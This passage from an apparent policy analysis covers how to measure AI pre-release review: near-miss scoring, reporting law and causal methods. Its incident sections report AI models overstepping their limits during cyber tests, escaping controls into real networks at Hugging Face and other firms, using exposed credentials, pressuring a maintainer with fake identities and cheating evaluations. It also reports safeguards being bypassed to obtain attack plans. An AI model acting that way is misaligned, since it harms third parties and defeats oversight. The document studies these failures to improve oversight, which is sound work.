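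Analysts with long experience in aviation read each report for urgent hazards and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter, and removes other details that could identify anyone. The rest goes into a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it, without naming the reporter.

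The stamped slip can protect the pilot who reported from a penalty. If the FAA later discovers that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence as long as the pilot reported within ten days and did not act deliberately. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it does not apply if the FAA has found the pilot in violation within the previous five years.

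This system is very good at finding hazards, but NASA warns that its database cannot show how often they occur, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events people report. The immunity also skews the sample, since a pilot who has broken a rule has more reason to file than one who has only noticed a confusing sign. A similar system for AI could help reviewers choose what to test next, but a fall in reports wouldn't show that review had worked.

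### Scoring precursors in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators needed to use near misses to measure risk as well as to warn of accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators made a similar mistake with the reactor near full power, and about half the core melted.

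The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to core damage (severe overheating of the reactor's fuel). Plant owners have to report specified failures, usually within 60 days, so the programme depends much less on voluntary reporting than NASA's does. Analysts select the events that might matter and run each through a computer model of that plant. They mark whatever failed as failed and leave everything else at its normal failure rate. The model calculates the probability that the core would have been damaged.

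In an invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the grid, and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second generator works, but it had a 3 per cent chance of failing too. If it had failed, the operators would have had a 10 per cent chance of not restoring power in time. The event's score is 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.003. If the first generator failed because of bad shared fuel, the second might have had a 30 per cent chance of failing, and the score would be 0.03. Analysts who assume that defences fail independently can therefore underestimate an event's score tenfold.

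When equipment has been broken for weeks before anyone notices, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that period. An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The commission scored this event at about six in a thousand, but a count of accidents would not include it.

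Adding the scores estimates how many accidents to expect from events like those that occurred. The estimate is sound if the scores are right and every accident would have to pass through exactly one scored event. Both conditions are easier to meet for a reactor than for an AI model, because engineers know a plant's layout and have decades of data on its pumps and valves, while an attacker can invent a new way to cause harm with a model.

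### Heinrich's accident triangle

Instead of using scores, many safety managers count minor events, on the theory that these rise and fall with major ones. The theory goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance company employee. In a 1931 book, he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. The ratio, drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, seemed to show that preventing the less serious accidents would also prevent the major ones.

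Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records have not survived. The safety engineer Fred Manuele has argued that belief in the ratio led companies to concentrate on frequent small accidents, while serious accidents had other causes. The usual example is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe, but rates of cuts and falls are a poor measure of whether a tower full of fuel will overflow.

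Some evidence supports Heinrich. In 2018, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore analysed records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that less severe injuries helped to predict later deaths at the same site, probably because badly run sites have more accidents of every kind. The triangle seems useful where minor and major events share causes, but misleading otherwise.

In AI misuse, the number of near misses often seems to be a poor guide to the risk of serious events. Suppose there are 100 near misses in a year. Ninety involve scam emails, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a serious event, and 10 involve AI agents loose in real networks, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of serious events is 0.009 from the emails and 0.1 from the agents. A safeguard that prevents 60 of the email cases would reduce near misses by 60 per cent but expected serious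 events by less than 6 per cent. Scoring each near miss by its chance of becoming a serious event would account for this difference.

### Scoring three invented AI events

In this invented year, a serious event means an attack that closes several hospitals for a week. Reviewers learn of three near misses:

| Event | What else had to go wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gets a model to produce a working attack on hospital software, then abandons the plan | The criminal goes ahead (10%) and the hospitals fail to contain the attack (10%) | 0.01 |
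| A model under test enters a hospital supplier's real network before the testers stop it | The testers miss the alarm (25%) and the supplier's defences fail (20%) | 0.05 |
| A misuse filter fails for a weekend | A capable attacker notices (2%) and the attack succeeds (10%) | 0.002 |

**Expected serious events = 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.062**

If the same three events happened every year, with independent outcomes each time, they would lead to a serious event about once every 16 years. The testing accident accounts for four-fifths of the total, which a count of three near misses would not show. The scorers also have to check that the events are separate. If the filter failure let the criminal get the attack, the first and third events belong to one sequence, and adding both counts some of the danger twice.

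The scores are much less certain than their decimals suggest. If experts think the testing accident could deserve anything from 0.01 to 0.25, the total could be anything from 0.022 to 0.262. Uncertainty this large can easily hide a real improvement. Suppose three similar events happen the next year, but better monitoring has halved the true score of the testing accident, bringing the total down to 0.037. If a new, more pessimistic panel doubles every score, it will report 0.074. The published figure will have risen by about a fifth even though risk has fallen by about 40 per cent.

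One remedy is to have the same panel score both years' events in mixed order and without dates. The panel may still be too pessimistic, but it will be about equally pessimistic for both years, so the comparison between years is more reliable than either total.

Better reporting also distorts the trend in near misses, as it does for attacks. If 60 near misses happen in one year and people report a fifth of them, the reviewers receive 12 reports. If near misses then halve to 30 but people report three-fifths of them, the reviewers receive 18. In a real case, Anthropic was late to discover a fourth testing accident, which dated from January, three months before the earliest one then known. Adding it changed the start of the trend as well as the total.

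When detection improves, evaluators can search the old records again with the new method, as Anthropic did, so that the two years are comparable. If the old records no longer exist, they can measure the trend using only events so obvious that somebody would have reported them under either system.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The real near misses of 2026 came largely from security testing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), they used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other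 services. The incident did real harm, and it was also a near miss because intruders with that much access could have done far more.

The breach had precursors of its own:

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the internet without permission | The people who later lead the response don't know how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
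| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Staff make repairs, and testing restarts |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity | OpenAI starts to stop the tests, and links them to the breach the next day |

OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Someone who scored the May and June events by what they could lead to, rather than by what they had done so far, might have stopped the tests. But hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and without that number nobody can tell whether the decision on 27 June was careless or reasonable. Under a new rule, staff who receive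 the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident mainly shows a gap in what pre-release review covers. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a review tied to release would probably not have included it. The incident says less about what customers could do with OpenAI's products, because in later tests the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

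### The British institute's test

Government testers at the AI Security Institute also had an accident the same month, while running one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

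This is close to a textbook near miss. To score it, an analyst would ask how likely a typical maintainer was to approve the code, how many people would have installed it, and whether those users' defences would have stopped it. The institute has published no such score, though it has published more than most. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the institute, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, released some of its test prompts.

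The same article relays the criticism that the institute should obviously have kept the models off the open internet after the Hugging Face breach. The dates support this criticism. OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach on 21 July, and on the same day, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute's own test started on 25 July. The institute concedes that it was too slow to revisit its judgement about internet access as models improved. Its security team contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it on 28 July, but noticed it only through general network monitoring because the test itself was not monitored.

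The number of near misses here depends on whether we count exercises (one), runs (10) or actions (19). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports near misses in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was one run in 35, or 3 per cent. The runs were not independent. OpenAI's model reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public (OpenAI, 2026), so one near miss helped to cause the next.

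UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. By 1 December it was again publishing results for models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, which lasted about nine weeks.

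The accident also led to a new test. On 28 September the institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The near miss changed what reviewers look for, which is also the main way NASA's system helps aviation.

### Irregular's test environment

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for accidents in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six test runs in which models got into the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

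In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour and captured a security firm's credentials. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. A programme that waits for outside victims to complain will therefore record too few near misses.

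OpenAI and Meta had also reported that their models attacked real systems from Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and argues that the developers' disclosures are not materially separate incidents, because they share one underlying issue. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Woodward is right for measuring harm, since each company that a model broke into suffered separately. Counting by cause may be more useful for deciding what to repair. A good record would give both counts, and Irregular has not published a total.

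The shared cause also weakens an argument for relying on many outside testers. Three competing developers used the same supplier, so a single mistake exposed all of them. More safeguard testing would not have helped either, because the developers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

In these accidents, some models were working on tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. The test behind the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other without permission. Some of the British institute's prompts wrongly implied that there was no solution within the rules. In Irregular's tests, models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the simulated target. Near misses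 with a common cause are most useful when they lead to a repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable, to write explicit limits into every prompt and to watch each run live.

### Subtracting the harm caused by testing

A fair account of a review programme has to include the accidents it causes. Averted harm is measured as an expected value, so harm from testing should be too. Scoring the British accident as zero because a maintainer happened to refuse the code would ignore the chance that the code could have been accepted.

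The hypothetical review programme from earlier averted an expected $21 million in harm, at $200 million per serious attack. If it also caused the testing accident that scored 0.05, that accident's expected cost is 0.05 × $200 million, or $10 million. Suppose cleaning up the actual intrusion cost another $1 million. The programme's net benefit is then $10 million. On the more cautious assumption that most attackers could switch to another model, the programme averted only $8.4 million in harm, and the testing did $2.6 million more harm than it prevented.

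An evaluator should count an accident against a programme only if it would not have happened without the programme. OpenAI was running its own test when its models broke into Hugging Face, so that damage doesn't count against government review. The British accident does count against the British programme. Irregular's tests are harder to assign. Developers commissioned them for their own purposes, but if a government began to require such tests, some of the accidents would count against its programme.

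Anthropic stopped all external cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July accidents and had resumed them by the end of August. The pause may also have left weaknesses open longer if those tests would have caught them.

Defenders of testing can reply that the accidents revealed dangerous behaviour before it appeared in a product. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the episode as serious and worth learning from, although it caused no real-world harm. Such early warning is useful if somebody acts on it, and the new Astra test suggests that somebody did. But it doesn't cancel out the risk the accidents created, because a sealed test could have revealed much of the same behaviour without endangering anyone, and the institute's later simulations did reproduce it.

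### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act also imposes a reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
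|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
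| Are near misses covered? | Mostly not | Mostly not, though a breach may count before it causes wider harm |

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth can apply without any injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

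On a plain reading, most of the 2026 accidents fall outside this definition. In the British test, Mythos 5 deceived an outside maintainer, not its developer. In Irregular's tests, the models used access that had been left open. The Hugging Face breach is arguable because the models did get around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception and whether the test was designed to provoke it. If the breach qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, counting from the day it made the connection. The May and June warnings, which were the most useful at the time, would probably not have qualified.

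SB 53 has a second reporting channel that might capture some near misses. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries cover models that are never sold, but they describe risks rather than events, so a developer could write one without mentioning a near miss.

European law defines a serious incident mainly by its results, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the part most likely to apply to an event like the one at Hugging Face, but it is uncertain how far the duties extend to a research model that its developer never puts on the market. The code mentions near misses as a reason for a developer to review its safety plans, but its deadlines are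 for serious incidents.

The public doesn't know how these rules worked in practice last summer. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, argues that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. A definition that leaves out most near misses delays that evidence, often until after somebody has been hurt.

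### Confidentiality and immunity

Widening the definition would bring in more events only if people reported them. A developer that admits a near miss risks lawsuits, lost customers and an investigation. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in the same week that the company published its technical report. Other companies may decide that it is safer to disclose less. This is the argument for giving AI developers something like the protection that pilots have when they report near misses.

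The argument against granting immunity and confidentiality to developers who report near misses is that the companies whose systems the models entered never agreed to take part. Immunity could deprive those companies of compensation, and it could let a careless developer escape liability by filing a confidential report. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the problem was fixed. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and it is due to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

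Protection for near-miss reports could follow the aviation rules, which protect prompt reports of inadvertent mistakes but exclude accidents and crimes. Such rules would have protected an OpenAI engineer who reported the unauthorised internet access in May, or the alert on 27 June, but not the company once its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have kept every legal remedy, and other testers might have been warned two months before the British institute switched on its own internet access.

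Aviation's anonymous reporting will be hard to copy. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the details that make a report useful would often identify the company. Competitors might recognise the event even if the public didn't. A scheme could wait to publish until several developers had reported similar problems, but this would delay the warning.

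Near-miss reports also need a neutral recipient. The British institute has no power to punish developers, which helps, but it has had a near miss of its own and shouldn't score it. The American centre can't punish anyone either, though officials elsewhere in the same government restricted two models in June. METR already investigates such accidents for developers, but it depends on their consent for access. Publicity is also a problem. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. A confidential report to a body with no stake in the model would at least remove the motive to show off.

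## Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones

Findings, patch dates and near misses show what happened with review in place. Nobody can release the same model both with and without a review, so an evaluator who wants to estimate averted harm needs to use other, unreviewed models as a comparison.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

Officials pick models for review because they look dangerous, so simply comparing them with unreviewed models can make review look harmful. Seeing a doctor can look harmful for the same reason, since people who saw one last week are sicker on average than people who didn't. This error is called selection bias, and it occurs when two groups already differed before one of them received the treatment.

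In this invented example, review halves the number of serious misuse incidents in a model's first year:

| | Reviewed models | Incidents per reviewed model | Unreviewed models | Incidents per unreviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Less capable | 2 | 0.5 | 38 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 4.1 | 40 | 1.45 |

Reviewed models have nearly three times as many incidents on average as unreviewed ones, even though review halves the number in both rows. Comparing models of similar ability would correct this misleading result, but only if some highly capable models have not been reviewed. There are hardly any such models, because the American testing centre has agreements with every major US frontier developer.

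Open models, which the American scheme excludes, are the main unreviewed group. But their developers can't enforce safeguards or ban accounts after release, so reviewed closed models might have fewer incidents than open ones even if review had no effect.

Selection can also make review look more effective than it is. Officials briefed only some companies on the voluntary scheme, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that other firms may not opt in because they know too little about it. If those firms also have smaller safety teams, their models would have more failures than reviewed models even if review had no effect.

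In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's broke easily. Anthropic and OpenAI have also worked with government testers the longest. This pattern is equally consistent with government testing improving safeguards and with developers that care more about safeguards welcoming testers earlier.

A fairer comparison is between models just above and just below the classified threshold for covered models. These models are probably much alike, but only those above the threshold qualify for review. Economists use this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study scholarships by comparing students who barely passed an exam with students who barely failed. For AI models, only someone with a security clearance could make the comparison, and perhaps two or three models a year would be close enough to the threshold to include.

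### Difference-in-differences

Comparing each developer with its own past removes any fixed difference between developers, but an existing trend can then look like an effect of review. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes a case in which results had been improving before an AI system's launch. Average results were better after the launch than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued, so the launch seems to have done harm. Comparing results with a projection of the earlier trend is called an interrupted time series. It needs no comparison group, but it fails if something else changed at the same time as the launch.

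Difference-in-differences uses a second group to estimate what else changed. The evaluator measures the change in the group that got the treatment and subtracts the change in a group that didn't. Here the invented outcome is the number of serious safeguard failures that people discover in the first 90 days after release:

| | Failures before the scheme | Failures after it began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
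| Developers that joined | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Developers that stayed out | 15 | 11 | −4 |

**Estimated effect = (12 − 20) − (11 − 15) = −4**

After the scheme began, the developers that joined had 12 failures and the others had 11, so comparing the two groups would make review look slightly harmful. A before-and-after comparison of the developers that joined would suggest that review prevented 8 failures. But failures also fell by 4 among developers that did not join. Difference-in-differences subtracts that fall and gives an estimate of 4 failures prevented.

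The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without any review. That amount can be a number of failures or a percentage, and the choice affects the estimate. Failures in the unreviewed group fell by 27 per cent. The same percentage fall would have taken the reviewed group from 20 failures to 14.7, so review would be estimated to have prevented 2.7 failures instead of 4. An evaluator should choose between numbers and percentages before seeing the results.

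The assumption would fail badly if attackers switched models. Suppose that without review, failures would have fallen by 6 in both groups, to 14 in the first and 9 in the second. Review then leads some attackers to switch from the first group's models to the second's, which shifts two failures to the second group and gives the 12 and 11 in the table. The estimate is still 4 failures prevented, even though review prevented none.

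Other problems with the comparison are just as plausible. A developer may join a review program after an unusually bad few months, when its failures would probably have fallen anyway. People hunting for jailbreaks may concentrate on whichever model is newest and strongest. An improvement at OpenAI in autumn 2026 could be a response to the Hugging Face breach rather than to review. The comparison will also understate a review's benefit if developers outside the program copy a safeguard that the review helped to design.

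Evaluators usually check the assumption by seeing whether the two groups followed similar trends over several earlier periods. This check is less reliable for frontier models because government testers were already working with Anthropic and OpenAI long before the 2026 order. It might be better to measure the change at Google and xAI, which signed agreements with the American centre in May 2026, and subtract the change at Anthropic and OpenAI over the same months. The result would estimate the effect of starting government testing, if that effect had already levelled off at Anthropic and OpenAI.

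Even if the trends are parallel, the counts in the example are too small to rule out no effect. If failures occur independently, the 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from about 19 fewer failures to 11 more. The evaluator would need roughly 14 times as many failures in every cell to exclude zero. Scores from a common test would give more data than waiting for failures to surface, but the test has to be identical for every model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the response format can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of a review.

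### The disruptions of 2026

A natural experiment is an event that changes who gets a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which lets researchers compare the people it affected with those it didn't. Three political events in 2026 may qualify, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of any of them.

#### Models withheld from the British institute

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in early September to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly relays a report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From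 British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives the stated reason as securing US systems before partners got the models. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

An evaluator could compare the withheld models with ones the institute tested before release, such as GPT-5.6. The evaluator could count serious safeguard failures in the first 90 days after release, or measure how many hours a single outside team needs to break each released version.

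The US government may still have reviewed the models withheld from the UK AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a request that the US review come first, so the comparison may be between models with one government review and models with two. The institute also hadn't ended its pause in its highest-risk cyber tests, so it might not have run those tests on the September models even if it had received them.

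Reporting requirements also changed on 9 October, when the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The requirement covers most of the withheld models' first 90 days, which end on 21 December, but almost none of GPT-5.6's. The withheld models could therefore have more reported incidents simply because developers had to report them.

The institute could learn more by testing the withheld models now, with the methods and hours it would have used in September. If it found a serious flaw in the original release, an earlier British review might have caught that flaw. This would estimate what the institute missed by not testing earlier, but not the harm that followed.

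#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's two models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Data from this period could show what attackers do when a strong model becomes unavailable, but can't show what review does, because the government removed the models altogether.

Researchers would compare misuse at other developers before, during and after those 19 days. If confirmed attempts to get hacking help from other models jumped on 12 June and fell back on 1 July, attackers were probably switching to those models. That would help to estimate the share of attackers who have no substitute, one of the least certain inputs in the averted-loss formula. Major attacks would be too rare to use as an outcome, since even at two a year there is a 90 per cent chance of none in 19 days.

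Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the withdrawal, which is too short to establish a normal level of misuse. Ordinary customers also moved to other models, and some will have set off filters by accident, so the count should include only cases investigators have confirmed. The gradual return of Mythos 5 and the stricter filter on Fable 5 would also make it harder to define the end of the period. The other developers have the logs for this comparison, but they would have to pool them to follow attackers from one service to another.

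#### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the US government's first such request before a launch. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) reports that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI released it more widely in July.

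GPT-5.6 would differ in many ways from a model that went straight to the public, so it would be better to compare organisations. Suppose, using invented figures, that approved partners had installed patches on 70 per cent of affected machines when GPT-5.6 came out, and similar organisations without access had done so on 50 per cent. The gap is 20 percentage points. If the same two groups had reached 65 and 48 per cent for an earlier batch of flaws, difference-in-differences would subtract that earlier gap of 17 points and put the effect at 3 points.

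Most of the gap in the example comes from how officials chose partners, who are likely to be large and well run. Some partners may already have had a comparable model through Project Glasswing. When a partner's discovery leads to a patch in widely used software, organisations outside the group benefit too, which makes early access look less effective than it was.

*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the request to OpenAI came two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, so any change in cyber harm that summer could be due to either. OpenAI's executives also said that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet, so neither episode tests the framework that officials completed in August.

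### What reviewers could randomise

Random assignment deals with selection bias directly, because chance has no reason to pick the more dangerous models. Leaving a random half of frontier models untested would be indefensible. But reviewers can give every model a full standard review and use chance to decide how they spend the effort left over:

| What chance decides | What every model still gets | What the comparison would show |
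|---|---|---|
| Which models get extra hours | The standard hours | Whether longer reviews leave fewer escaped flaws |
| Which of two teams does the review | The same hours, access and instructions | How far results depend on the testers |
| The order of the tests | Every test on the list | Whether tests suffer when they come last |
| Which safeguards a second team attacks without seeing the first team's results | One team's attack on every safeguard | How much a single team misses |

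Randomising whole models would be slow. Suppose a standard review leaves an average of four escaped flaws per model and a longer one leaves three. An evaluator would need about 43 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At a dozen models a year, the trial would take about seven years.

Each model has several safeguards, so a trial can randomly assign some of them to extra review. In a hypothetical trial, one team attacks 12 separate safeguards in each of five models, and reviewers randomly choose six per model for a second team to attack as well. Within 90 days of release, outsiders find 6 serious flaws in the 30 safeguards that both teams attacked and 15 in the 30 that only one team attacked. If the second team had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4 per cent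 of the time. A trial of five models might take less than a year.

Kaur recommends that testers fix their harm categories, sampling plan and decision rules before anyone decides on a release. For a randomised review, the sealed plan should also include the results of the lottery that picks which safeguards a second team will review. Developers shouldn't learn those results until they have handed over the final version, because they could otherwise strengthen only the selected safeguards.

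### Objections to randomised review

Members of the public bear the risk of a missed flaw, and they haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. If officials have good reason to think a second team would find something dangerous in a particular filter, they shouldn't leave it to chance whether that team reviews it. They can send the team and exclude that filter from the trial, but the trial then provides no evidence about the safeguards that worried them most.

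The objection is weaker for the remaining safeguards, because second teams are scarce and some safeguards will go without one however officials assign them. In 2008, Oregon faced a similar shortage when far more people wanted public health insurance than the state could cover. It held a lottery, which many people considered fair and which also gave researchers one of the best studies of the effects of health insurance.

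Some statistical problems are harder to avoid. If the second team finds a flaw in one filter, the developer should look for the same flaw in its other filters. This protects the public, but it also improves the safeguards in the comparison group, so the trial will underestimate the second team's effect. Flaws in one model may also share a cause, in which case 60 safeguards provide much less information than 60 independent ones would.

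A trial of extra review also can't show the effect of review as a whole. If the first hundred hours of testing close eight flaws and the next hundred close two, a trial that randomises the second hundred will measure only the effect of closing those two. Scaling that result up to all two hundred hours would greatly underestimate the effect of the whole review.

Results may also go out of date before the trial ends. Researchers who study prediction tools in medicine and criminal justice have this problem, because they can't run a new trial every time a developer updates a tool. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an old trial to calculate upper and lower bounds on a new tool's effect. The method works best when researchers eventually learn the right answer for every person in the trial.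 Security reviewers never get a complete list of flaws, so they can't apply the method directly.

Evaluators can still report upper and lower limits. Suppose an earlier trial found that a second team catches 40 per cent of the flaws the first team missed. In a new model, 70 per cent of the missed flaws are in kinds of safeguard that the trial covered, and 30 per cent are in a new kind. If the old result still holds for the familiar kinds, the second team will catch at least 28 per cent of all the missed flaws (0.7 × 40) if it catches none in the new kind, and at most 58 per cent (28 + 30) if it catches all of them.

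### Covert tests after release

In a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary customers and try to misuse a product that is already on sale. The developer can't prepare for the test date or supply a special version. The investigators need no agreement with the developer, so they can test reviewed and unreviewed models in the same way. Another reason to test after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that some harms appear only in deployment and pre-release tests can't predict every failure.

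In spring 2026, GAO tested the four most-used AI services (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) on planning physical attacks rather than hacking. It published the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). With advice from experts, the investigators prepared two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two services to each.

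All four services produced a usable plan in less than 12 hours. Each service's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, deleting information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to GAO's summary, the information wasn't new, but the services assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken.

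These results provide little evidence about whether review works. Every service failed, so there is no difference between services to explain. The report identifies the services only by letter, so readers cannot check whether the two developers with a longer history of government testing did better. The investigators assigned scenarios at random, so they could not choose which company got the easier one. But each service faced only one scenario, so a difference between two services could have come from the scenario. The test also took place before the June order and the August framework.

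The timing makes the test a possible baseline. GAO could repeat it in 2027 with a hacking scenario added, give every scenario to every service, and record exact hours instead of an upper limit of 12. Several investigators would need to test each service separately, using new techniques as well as the old ones, which developers will probably have blocked by then. Adding a few services from developers outside the scheme would provide a comparison group for a difference-in-differences analysis.

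### What airports learned from covert tests

American airports have decades of experience with covert testing. In one round, undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security carried banned items past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The results leaked to ABC News in 2015, and officials confirmed the figure in CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

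The common objection that testers are unrealistically good doesn't explain the 2015 result. According to Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, the department's inspector general said those investigators had no specialised background or training. A TSA administrator had raised the objection in 2013, telling Congress that the agency's own red team were "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly, according to Good Morning America.

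More importantly, test results can depend on who does the testing. TSA had local staff and headquarters staff run the same test scenarios, and GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared the results of more than 15,000 tests. In all three six-month periods GAO examined, screeners at passenger checkpoints caught fewer items when headquarters staff ran the tests. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were acceptably close.

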